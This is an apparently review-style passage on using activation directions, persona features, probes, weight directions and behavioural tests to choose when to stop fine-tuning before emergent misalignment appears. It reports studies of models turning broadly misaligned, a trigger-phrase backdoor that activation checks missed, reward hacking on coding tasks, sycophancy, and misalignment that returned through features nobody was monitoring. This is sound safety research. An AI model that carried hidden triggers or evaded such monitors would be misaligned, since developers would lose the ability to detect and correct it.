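When fine-tuning adds a behaviour, the model's activations change as well as its answers. The order matters for early stopping because checking the activations gives extra warning only if they change first. A developer could then stop the run before any harmful answer appears. Most of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment after SFT, and much of it compares only the original model with the finished one, so it can't show which changed first.

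### Finding a direction and testing it

Researchers usually look for a direction, a pattern in the activations that grows stronger as the behaviour does. The simplest method is to record the activations while a model writes misaligned answers and while it writes aligned ones, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{mis}} - \bar h_{\text{al}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{mis}} - \bar h_{\text{al}} \rVert}$$

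$\bar h_{\text{mis}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{al}}$ are the two averages, and the division gives $v$ a length of one. The strength of the direction in any activations $h$ is the dot product $v \cdot h$. For example, if activations had only two numbers and averaged (3, 1) for misaligned answers and (1, 1) for aligned ones, the direction would be (1, 0). Activations of (2, 5) would have a strength of 2 along it.

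Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't require sorting answers in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* uses one that splits GPT-4o's activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. The paper selects 1,000 features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad data, then tests which of them affect behaviour. It names the most influential one the "toxic persona" because it responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

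A feature can become more active during training without causing the new behaviour. A model that writes more about crime will have more active crime-related features, whatever made it write about crime. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that training data which moved a model further along an "evil" direction also made its answers more evil, but they describe this evidence as correlational.

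To test for causation, researchers change the activations directly. They can add the direction, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ for some strength $\alpha$, or remove it, replacing $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)v$. In the example above, removing it turns (2, 5) into (0, 5). If adding the direction makes an ordinary model misaligned, the direction is enough to produce the behaviour. If removing it from a misaligned model restores good answers, the behaviour depended on it. Any large change to the activations can alter a model's answers, so a convincing test also needs a random direction for comparison.

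According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, but was less effective in a model trained on bad legal advice.

### A persona that exists before fine-tuning

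Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found that much of the misaligned persona is already present in the model before fine-tuning. An early checkpoint might therefore be unsafe even though fine-tuning has had little time to build the persona.

Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in the activations therefore came from the description. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences, which together form a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

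Adding this shared structure to the original model's activations at five increasing strengths made 0.0, 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent of its answers misaligned. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. Removing the subspace throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, whereas removing a random subspace left them at 27.5 per cent.

When Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. The model may have developed other ways of producing the same behaviour during training, or removal after training may be a weaker intervention. If there are other ways, measuring along the original directions would detect less of the misalignment late in a run than early on.

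Removing the persona during training also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on. Its adherence to that task, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.90 to zero. Nadaf cautions that this measure came from the same alignment scores as the main result, so a general rise in alignment would lower it automatically. Even so, unlike the safe checkpoints in Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn its task without the persona.

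Early stopping can't remove a persona that the model already learned in pretraining or instruction tuning. At most, it can limit how strongly fine-tuning ties that persona to the model's ordinary answers.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

The number of weights that fine-tuning trains can affect whether it uses the persona. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, using LoRA or full fine-tuning. They computed a persona direction as a difference of averages and compared it with the overall change in each model's activations. In the table, a cosine of 1 means the activations moved exactly along the persona direction, 0 means the movement was unrelated to it, and −1 means they moved the opposite way.

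| Training | Cosine with persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that low-rank LoRA has too little capacity to learn a separate solution for insecure code, so it uses the existing persona as an easy way to lower the loss. Before training, pushing the activations towards the persona lowered the loss more on insecure code than on secure code. By the end of full fine-tuning, the same push made almost no difference.

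The size of the internal change would have been a misleading warning sign of misalignment here. Full fine-tuning moved the activations about 1.75 times as far as rank-1 LoRA did, yet produced almost no misalignment. Even with rank-1 LoRA, the change had a cosine of 0.17 with the persona direction, so only about 3 per cent of its squared length lay along that direction.

The cosine averaged −0.07 over four runs of full fine-tuning on insecure code and over four runs on secure code, so the negative value is not specific to insecure code. Full fine-tuning can still cause misalignment, as about 22 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned after training on bad medical advice. The strong effect of low-rank LoRA did not appear in Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion weights.

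These cosines all come from finished models, but Drake and Eberstadt tested the behaviour of checkpoints from a full fine-tune on insecure code. At step 11, six of 800 answers were misaligned, and no later checkpoint did worse. Meanwhile, the rate of insecure code rose from 3.1 per cent at step 11 to 13.9 per cent by step 67. The model therefore showed no misaligned phase at the checkpoints they tested, and stopping early would only have prevented it from learning more of the task.

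They also looked for a hidden early phase by keeping only the largest components of the final weight change and measuring how these moved the activations. They moved them away from the persona every time. However, this test describes the finished update, whose largest components did not necessarily form first. Activation readings taken throughout the LoRA runs, which did move towards the persona, would be more informative about early stopping.

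Suppressing the persona during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt subtracted the persona direction from the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24 to 50 per cent, compared with 16 to 19 per cent when a random direction was used. They believe training compensated for the subtraction by strengthening the persona. Preventive steering, which Kaczér and colleagues tested, instead adds the unwanted direction.

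### The first steps and the phase change

A rank-1 LoRA adapter makes a new direction unusually easy to track during training. It adds the product of a column and a row of numbers to a layer's weights. The row determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input, and the column determines the single direction in which it can push the layer's output. Researchers can therefore compare the column at successive training steps.

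Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that one such adapter is enough to make a model broadly misaligned. They also identified a phase change in training, when the model suddenly learns the directions needed for misalignment. This is the evidence most relevant to early stopping, because a checkpoint from before the phase change should lack those directions.

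A sudden transition can still happen early in training. Turner and colleagues built their data sets from harmful medical, financial and sports advice. In Schreiber and Goldstein's medical runs, the safe checkpoints all came within the first four steps. Stopping before a phase change is useful only if the model has learned enough by then.

Before training, Nadaf calculated the first update that Adam would make and checked whether it would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely relative to aligned answers. For 69 per cent of the 75 groups of questions tested, insecure code had a stronger effect than the same code presented as teaching material. But the difference was only about 7 per cent of the effect that both kinds of data produced, and harmless chat had a stronger effect than insecure code. The signal is therefore present at the first step, but it barely distinguishes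 harmful data from harmless data.

Nadaf then trained the models and measured them at six checkpoints between steps 20 and 375. Questions with a high first-step reading tended to move furthest towards misaligned answers, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80. A line fitted to this relationship had almost the same slope at step 20 as at step 375, so Nadaf concludes that the pattern had fully formed by step 20. But the slope only describes differences between questions, so the overall tendency towards misaligned answers could still have been rising after that.

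This series does not show whether activations change before outputs, because it tracks the probabilities of prepared answers, which are outputs. It would also have been a poor guide to which run to stop, because the teaching-material run also moved towards misaligned answers. By the end, a judge rated 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of its answers as misaligned, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the insecure-code run.

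### Persona features as an early warning

OpenAI's strongest evidence for an early warning of misalignment comes from fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of insecure code or bad health advice. When 5 per cent of the examples were bad, the toxic persona feature's activation rose substantially, although the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad data for health and at 75 per cent for code.

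Each mixture was a separate run, so the experiment shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioural test, but not that it rises before the test detects a change within a run. An early checkpoint from a run on entirely bad data, taken after 300 examples, has seen as many bad examples as a model fully trained on the 5 per cent mixture. It differs from that model because it has seen none of the mixture's 5,700 good examples.

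Nadaf's experiment still gives some reason to expect the feature to rise first. Weak doses of the persona produced very few misaligned answers. A test with 200 answers would miss a misalignment rate of 0.3 per cent more than half the time, even if the internal change were easy to measure. If the persona grows gradually during training, it should pass through these weak levels before the test detects any misalignment. If it grows suddenly, as the phase change suggests, the feature might rise only a few steps before the test detects misalignment.

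Internal readings may also reveal problems that a particular test misses. OpenAI's researchers trained one model to cheat on programming tasks, and it scored zero on their main misalignment test. But the toxic persona feature was more active than before, and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

Activation readings can also miss a problem, because they depend on the prompts used. Su and colleagues trained models on 500 malicious examples that began with a trigger phrase and 500 harmless examples without it. On prompts without the trigger, both the activation along the evil direction and the model's behaviour stayed near their original levels. A developer who checked activations only on such prompts would have seen no reason to stop training.

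Missing the best moment to stop training may matter less if the change is easy to undo. OpenAI reports that 30 steps of SFT on secure code (120 examples) removed all measured misalignment from a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than the secure-code training did. Training on good data from another subject may therefore suppress the broad misalignment while leaving more of the originally trained behaviour in place.

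OpenAI suggests that these preliminary methods could become an early-warning system. To test such a system, researchers would have to record the persona reading and the model's answers at successive checkpoints of the same run, stop when the reading crossed a preset level, and check how much of the task the model had learned. They would also need harmless runs to count false alarms. Neither OpenAI's researchers nor Nadaf nor Drake and Eberstadt tested early stopping this way.

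### Persona-model collapse

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to tell personas apart and play them consistently, in addition to strengthening an evil persona.

In one study, models answered a questionnaire about morality in the role of 100 different people. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings on the scale 19 per cent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. Across four models, the consistency of repeated answers to the same question in the same role fell by an average of 75 per cent after training on insecure code and 60 per cent after training on secure code, so most of that loss also occurred with harmless fine-tuning.

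To look for a matching internal change, Costa and Vicente gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 persona descriptions and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied along. They used the participation ratio:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If four directions have equal variance, the ratio is 4. If one of them has nine times the variance of each of the others, the ratio falls to 1.7, because most of the differences between personas now lie along a single direction. Moving every persona equally far in an evil direction would leave the ratio unchanged, which makes this a different test from measuring the strength of a persona direction.

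Training on insecure code lowered the ratio at the model's final layer by 10.5 per cent. Training on secure code produced a drop roughly a third as large. Averaged over all 94 layers, the two changes differed by only half a percentage point. Each version came from a single training run.

Costa and Vicente compared only the original and finished models, so their results do not show whether the personas become less distinct before, during or after the change in behaviour, or whether an early checkpoint would preserve them. They propose tracking both changes through training.

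### Probe readings under DPO

None of these persona experiments used preference pairs. Research on DPO has instead examined whether a probe can still detect a behaviour while training reduces it.

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained Gemma-3-1B to respond less abusively to toxic comments. The model wrote five responses to each comment. Either a text classifier or one or more probes then picked the least toxic as the chosen answer and the most toxic as the rejected one.

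The experiment tested two kinds of probe that weren't used to choose the pairs. Held-out probes were trained before DPO, and retrained probes were trained on the model's activations afterwards. The table gives each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic response above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Before DPO, 23 per cent of the model's responses were toxic.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic responses after DPO | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
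|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity became harder to detect when the classifier chose the pairs, but remained easy to detect when probes chose them. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model keeps the features a probe uses because they help it learn to separate the pairs that the probe chose.

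The evidence for this is thin. Each row comes from one run, and the toxicity rates come from 100 prompts. Retrained probes should normally do at least as well as old ones, because they are trained on the new activations. In the classifier run they did worse, perhaps because the model now produced too few toxic responses to train them on. Wehner and Fritz recorded probe accuracy during training, but they base their conclusions on the finished models.

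Their SFT experiment is closer to the situation of a developer watching for a new behaviour. One epoch of ordinary SFT on toxic comments raised the share of toxic responses from 22 to 38 per cent, and held-out probes still had an AUC of 0.957. So a probe built before fine-tuning can keep working while the behaviour becomes more common.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tracked probe readings during DPO on OLMo 3 7B. DPO normally makes this model more sycophantic, meaning it abandons its answer more often when a user objects, so they penalised the model for relying on a sycophancy direction. The original direction's AUC for detecting sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained probe detected it perfectly at every step they measured. Without the penalty, lowering the learning rate also reduced sycophancy,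 but the DPO loss improved less.

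## How to choose the stopping point

A model's skill at its task, its general abilities and its unwanted behaviour can change at different steps, so a stopping rule has to specify what to measure and when to act. The rule has four parts. The signal is the quantity the developer measures, such as validation loss. The evaluation interval is the number of steps between measurements. The tolerance is the smallest change that counts as an improvement, and the patience is how many measurements in a row can show no improvement before training stops.

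### The standard rule

With validation loss as the signal, the usual rule works as follows:

1. Set aside some examples as a validation set, and set a counter to zero.
2. Train for one evaluation interval, then compute the validation loss.
3. If the loss is below the lowest so far by more than the tolerance, save the weights, record the new lowest loss and reset the counter. Otherwise, add one to the counter.
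4. Stop if the counter has reached the patience or the run has reached its maximum length. Otherwise, go back to item 2.
5. Keep the saved weights, not the latest ones.

If the tolerance is too large for the patience, the run can stop while the loss is still falling. Suppose the loss falls by 0.004 at every evaluation and the tolerance is 0.01. With a patience of two, the run stops after two evaluations. With a patience of three, the total fall reaches 0.012 at the third evaluation, which counts as an improvement and resets the counter.

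Patience is necessary because validation loss rarely falls smoothly to a single minimum. *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation* (Prechelt, 1998) describes a small network whose validation error had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest was at epoch 205. Training to epoch 400 took about seven times as long as stopping shortly after a good early minimum at epoch 45, but lowered the validation error by only 1.1 per cent.

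Prechelt compared 14 rules of three kinds. One kind uses the generalisation loss, which is the percentage by which the current validation error $E_{\text{va}}(t)$ exceeds the lowest so far, $E_{\text{opt}}(t)$:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{\text{va}}(t)}{E_{\text{opt}}(t)} - 1\right)$$

If the lowest error so far is 0.40 and the current error is 0.42, the generalisation loss is 5 per cent. One kind of rule stops training when this loss passes a threshold between 1 and 5 per cent. Another kind divides the loss by a measure of how fast the training error is still falling, because a rise in error is more likely to be temporary while the network is learning quickly.

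The remaining kind stops when the validation error has risen at several successive checks. Patience instead counts the checks that fail to beat the best result so far. If the losses are 0.40, 0.44, 0.42 and 0.41, the loss rises only once, but a patience of two runs out at the third measurement because neither 0.44 nor 0.42 beats 0.40.

Prechelt compared 14 stopping rules in 1,296 training runs on 12 problems. The slowest rule took about four times as long as the fastest and gave about 4 per cent less error on test data. In 59 per cent of runs, the fastest rule found the lowest validation error that any of the rules reached, and the slowest did so in 80 per cent. Prechelt therefore recommends a fast rule unless a small improvement is worth much longer training.

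Those networks had at most a few dozen hidden units and could train for up to 3,000 epochs, so the exact trade-off may not carry over to fine-tuning a language model for an epoch or two. In fine-tuning, the answers may also keep improving well after the validation loss reaches its lowest point, a problem that patience can't solve.

### A rule offered as a service

Together AI, which fine-tunes open models for customers, describes the standard rule for both SFT and DPO in its *Early stopping* documentation. By default, the patience is two and the tolerance is zero. The first evaluation doesn't count towards the patience, but its loss is the initial baseline for later evaluations.

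In the company's example, a customer orders five epochs, or 120 steps, with ten evaluations, one every 12 steps. The validation loss is lowest at step 48 and does not improve at steps 60 and 72. The service then stops the run, delivers the weights from step 48 and refunds the 48 unused steps.

The signal is validation loss in every case. For DPO jobs, Together AI also reports the KL divergence from the reference model, the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, and separate log-probabilities for preferred and rejected answers. Customers can watch these for drift, but the automatic rule doesn't use them. That matters for DPO because Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss had a worse win rate than later ones.

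Some services have no early-stopping rule. OpenAI lists four settings for DPO: the batch size, β, a learning-rate multiplier and the number of epochs. The developer chooses the length of the run in advance.

### Ending the run or choosing afterwards

A developer can use the signal to decide when to stop training, or train to the planned end and then use it to choose among saved checkpoints. A signal that works well for one approach may not suit the other. In *Don't stop me now*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using small networks on 26 tabular data sets and a larger network on two image data sets.

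Selecting a checkpoint after training by the measure of interest, such as accuracy, often worked as well as selecting by validation loss, or better. When the same measure also determined when to stop training, accuracy and similar measures could do worse than the loss. A likely reason is that accuracy changes in jumps. It can stay level for several evaluations while the model is still improving, which uses up the patience (the number of evaluations allowed without improvement before training stops).

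These models were classifiers, but scores for written answers are also noisy and can stay level for a while. A developer who selects by task score is therefore safer choosing a checkpoint after training ends, or setting a long patience.

### What each signal can detect

No single signal covers all four kinds of overfitting.

| Signal | Detects | Cost of each check | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Worse fit to held-out examples, overconfidence | Low, with no answers to generate | Better or worse answers, harm outside the task |
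| Task score or win rate | Quality of complete answers | Generating and judging hundreds of answers | Lost abilities, harm outside the task |
| General benchmark | Loss of the abilities it tests | Generating and marking answers | Loss of other abilities |
| KL divergence | How far the output probabilities have moved | Running both models on the same answers | Whether the change is good or bad |
| Behavioural safety test | Harmful answers to the test prompts | Generating and judging many answers | Rare harms, harms on other prompts |
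| Weight direction | Movement towards a known bad behaviour | Low, once the direction is available | Unknown harms, other routes to the same harm |

The time and computation needed for task scores matter most for agents, which carry out a task over many actions. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes SFT runs whose validation loss was always lowest at step 600. Because each check required running the agent on four benchmarks, the researchers scored only four checkpoints from each of three runs. One run scored best at step 600, but the other two scored best at the last step, 1,396. Validation loss took little computation to measure, but it picked the best of the four checkpoints in only one of the three runs.

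*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports a similar gap in another set of agents. In 10 of 11 SFT runs, validation loss was lowest after the first epoch, while success on held-out questions always peaked in the third epoch or later. The researchers tested some of these checkpoints on 3,000 questions each, but the differences between neighbouring checkpoints were still often smaller than the uncertainty in their scores. If a model answers half of 3,000 questions correctly, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.8 percentage points either side of its score.

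In preference training, checkpoints can also be compared on held-out preference pairs, which is easier than judging generated answers. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the checkpoint with the largest share of pairs for which training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Each pair counts equally, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the result as they can with the loss. But Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relation between this kind of ranking accuracy and win rates under DPO, so it doesn't replace judging the model's own answers.

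KL divergence predicted forgetting fairly well in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, so a rise in it is a useful warning to check the model's general abilities. It is a poor stopping rule by itself because it also rises as the model learns the task, and a value that is safe for one task may be far too high for another.

A test for one harm can miss another. Among Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code runs, 15 ended with lower scores for alignment, truthfulness or both, but only five scored lower on both. The alignment test alone would have missed eight of the 15, and the truthfulness test alone would have missed two.

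### Watching the direction of the weights

Schreiber and Goldstein also describe a signal from Fierro and Roger (2025) that needs no generated answers. It compares the change in the weights since the start of training with a direction associated with misalignment. One way to obtain such a direction, $w$, is to train one copy of the model to misbehave and another to behave well, then subtract the second set of weights from the first. If $\theta_0$ is the starting weights and $\theta_t$ the weights at step $t$, the similarity is

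$$\cos_t = \frac{(\theta_t - \theta_0)\cdot w}{\lVert \theta_t - \theta_0\rVert\,\lVert w\rVert}$$

If a model has only two weights, $w$ is (1, 0) and training has changed the weights by (3, 4), the cosine similarity between $w$ and the change is 0.6. A change of (0.03, 0.04) also gives 0.6, because cosine similarity ignores the size of the change. A developer should therefore also track how far the weights have moved along $w$, which is 3 for the first change and 0.03 for the second.

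Two unrelated directions among billions of weights have a similarity very close to zero, so even a small value can be meaningful. Researchers have to compare a run with harmless ones to judge which values indicate danger. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the evidence so far covers only models with 7 billion weights. The signal could also miss harm that training produces in a different way. In the *BLOCK-EM* experiments, for example, misalignment returned through internal features that the researchers hadn't penalised.

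### A choice among eight checkpoints

A stopping rule needs at least one task signal and one harm signal. A task signal doesn't measure what else the model is losing, so a developer who follows it alone may train for too long. The starting model usually scores best on a harm signal, so using that signal alone would favour not fine-tuning at all.

In this hypothetical example, a shop fine-tunes its customer-service assistant for 400 steps and saves eight checkpoints. It tests each checkpoint on 300 customer questions, a general benchmark and 300 prompts designed to reveal harmful behaviour. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 41 on the customer questions and 78 on the benchmark, and gave no harmful answers.

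| Step | Validation loss | Task score | General score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 66 | 78 | 0% |
| 100 | 0.95 | 77 | 77 | 0% |
| 150 | 0.97 | 84 | 77 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.01 | 85 | 75 | 0.3% |
| 250 | 1.08 | 87 | 73 | 0.7% |
| 300 | 1.17 | 88 | 70 | 2.0% |
| 350 | 1.26 | 88 | 66 | 4.0% |
| 400 | 1.35 | 89 | 61 | 7.0% |

The standard rule with a patience of two would stop training at step 200 and keep the checkpoint from step 100, which has a task score of only 77. Selecting by task score would keep the checkpoint from step 400, where 7 per cent of the answers are harmful.

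Before seeing the results, the shop decided to accept a loss of at most three points on the benchmark and a harm rate of at most 0.5 per cent. The four checkpoints from step 50 to step 200 met both limits, and step 200 had the best task score. But a score of 85 per cent on 300 questions has a standard error of about two points, so the shop also decided to take the earliest acceptable checkpoint within two points of the best. This was step 150, which scored one point lower on the task than step 200 but two points higher on the benchmark.

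Setting the limits in advance matters because someone who sees the table first can easily justify accepting step 250, which has a better task score and only two harmful answers.

### Harms too rare to see

The harm rate of 0 per cent at step 150 is less reassuring than it looks. If a model gives harmful answers at a true rate $p$, the chance that $n$ independent answers contain none is

$$(1-p)^n$$

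If 1 per cent of a model's answers are harmful, a sample of 300 answers has a 5 per cent chance of containing no harmful ones. If the rate is 0.1 per cent, that chance rises to 74 per cent, yet a model that holds 10,000 conversations a day would still give about ten harmful answers daily.

If a test finds no harmful answers among 300, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The shop's limit was 0.5 per cent, so its test was too small to confirm that any checkpoint met it. The shop would need about 600 answers, none of them harmful, to confirm that limit, or about 3,000 to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 completions per model. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, a sample of that size would contain no harmful completions about half of the time.

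These figures are optimistic because they assume that the answers are independent and that the prompts resemble what users will ask. Three answers to each of 100 prompts give less information than one answer to each of 300. If a behaviour appears only after a trigger phrase, no number of answers will reveal it unless a prompt contains the phrase.

Mistakes by the judge can cause the opposite problem. If an automated judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 200, a test of 300 harmless answers has a 78 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A rule that stops training at the first flagged answer would therefore stop most runs, so a person should read the flagged answers before stopping a run.

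Testing thousands of answers at every checkpoint is expensive. A developer can use a small test to reject the clearly harmful checkpoints and save a large test for the checkpoint the rule selects.

### Luck in the best score

The best checkpoint score is often partly due to luck. If eight checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent random error of two points, the highest score would be 2.8 points too high on average, or about four points with 31 checkpoints. Real errors are smaller when all the checkpoints are tested on the same questions, because a question that is too easy raises every checkpoint's score.

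In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) studied 75 completed SFT runs, mostly on mathematics, with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. For each run, they chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions and compared it with the last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on that half, but only 0.05 points better on the other half.

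In 60 of the mathematics runs, they also chose checkpoints using separate validation questions. Increasing the number of questions from 32 to just over 300 made the chosen checkpoint 0.32 points more accurate on the test. Choosing by validation accuracy gave a model only 0.01 points better than the last checkpoint (95 per cent interval −0.33 to 0.35), and choosing by validation loss gave one 0.70 points worse.

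Another method did about as well without needing the correct answers. For each question, Chang and colleagues took the answer that the most checkpoints gave, then kept the checkpoint that agreed with these answers most often. In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, both methods again worked better than choosing by validation loss, but not clearly better than keeping the last checkpoint.

These runs used small data sets, and the researchers measured only task accuracy. The results show that a developer shouldn't expect much extra accuracy from picking the best checkpoint instead of the last one in a run of sensible length. There is a stronger reason to choose an earlier checkpoint when later ones lose general abilities or become harmful, but the researchers didn't test for either problem.

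To get a fair estimate, the shop would test step 150 once on new customer questions and new harm prompts. If step 150 fails and the shop chooses another checkpoint, it has used those questions and prompts for selection, so it needs new ones to test that checkpoint.

### Other seeds and other data sets

The last safe step can differ between random seeds, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, so developers should test each run's own checkpoints if they can.

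A developer who has to fix the stopping step in advance can run several pilots with different seeds and use the earliest of their safe stopping steps. The next run could still turn harmful sooner. If the runs differ only by chance, the probability that a new run turns harmful before all $k$ pilots did is $1/(k+1)$, which is one in three after two pilots and one in ten after nine.

The stopping point also depends on the amount of data. When Fithian and colleagues trained on half as many programming problems, the epoch with the lowest validation loss moved from the second to the third on one benchmark and from the first to the second on the other. In the first case, the lowest loss came after more epochs but only about three-quarters as many steps, because each epoch covered half the data.

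### Checkpoints that have not cooled down

After choosing step 150, the shop might be tempted to train its next assistant for exactly 150 steps. The learning rate would then fall much sooner than it did in the original run. With a cosine schedule, a common choice, and leaving aside the warm-up at the start, the rate at step $t$ of a run planned for $T$ steps is

$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

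where $\eta_0$ is the highest rate. At step 150 of a 400-step run, the rate is still 69 per cent of its highest value, and the run has applied as much total learning rate as 134 steps at the full rate. A run planned for 150 steps applies only as much as 75 full-rate steps, and its rate has fallen to zero by the end. It would have to last about 268 steps to match the checkpoint's total.

The short run may therefore learn less of the task, but its weights settle during the cool-down because smaller steps let random differences between batches average out.

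O'Neill and colleagues tested how much the cool-down matters by comparing a cosine schedule with a constant learning rate. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA for one epoch on 5,000 examples from two customer tasks, using three batch sizes for each. At a low rate of 10⁻⁴, the constant schedule gave a lower validation loss in all six comparisons, by 0.018 on average. A cosine schedule applies only half as much total learning rate, which probably left the models trained with it undertrained. At 3 × 10⁻⁴, the two schedules gave almost the same loss.

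At 10⁻³, the learning rate they recommend for LoRA, the cosine schedule won all six comparisons by an average of 0.045. At three times that rate, the constant-rate runs became unstable and ended with losses 1.7 to 5.0 higher than at their best checkpoints. An earlier checkpoint is most valuable in such a run, though a lower learning rate would be a better remedy.

This comparison covers validation loss only, but the cool-down may also protect general abilities, as the same researchers' single eight-epoch comparison suggested for instruction-following.

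A developer can avoid the mismatch by deploying the exact checkpoint that passed the tests. They can also train separate runs of different lengths, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule, and choose among the finished models. This takes more compute, but the developer can repeat the recipe that produced the chosen model. The developer could also resume from the chosen checkpoint and lower the learning rate to zero over a few more steps, but this produces a new model that needs testing again.

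### What developers report

The Allen Institute for AI has changed how it sets the length of DPO runs. The report on its first open language model, *OLMo* (2024), describes three epochs of SFT followed by three epochs of DPO. The developers chose the SFT settings through small pilot experiments and took the DPO settings from earlier work.

In *Olmo 3* (2025), every DPO run lasts one epoch. The developers found that performance rose and then fell with further tuning, and that the peak depended on the task, so they tried different learning rates and numbers of preference pairs. They settled on 150,000 pairs for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, 200,000 for the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and 260,000 for the 7-billion-parameter instruction model.

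In a one-epoch run with a fixed batch size, the number of pairs determines the number of steps, so choosing a smaller data set is a form of early stopping. Each candidate length also gets its own complete run. But a smaller data set is also less varied, so we can't infer from the best size how many steps would have been best with the full set. If the best stopping point differs between tasks, the one chosen for a general assistant has to be a compromise.

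Smaller projects often choose from saved checkpoints instead. *StageWell* (2026), which presents a collection of Chinese conversations for emotional support, used different rules for SFT and DPO. For SFT, it kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on a validation set of 1 per cent of the data. For DPO, it held out no validation set and saved a checkpoint every 20 steps. When the training loss kept falling but the evaluation metric stopped improving, it preferred the checkpoint with the best metric.

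One DPO experiment kept at most ten checkpoints. If the training program deletes the oldest first, only checkpoints from the last 200 steps remain, and an early peak could be lost before anyone measures it. Schreiber and Goldstein ask companies that offer fine-tuning to give customers access to checkpoints and tools for monitoring alignment, so that customers can test for harm during a run as well as at the end.
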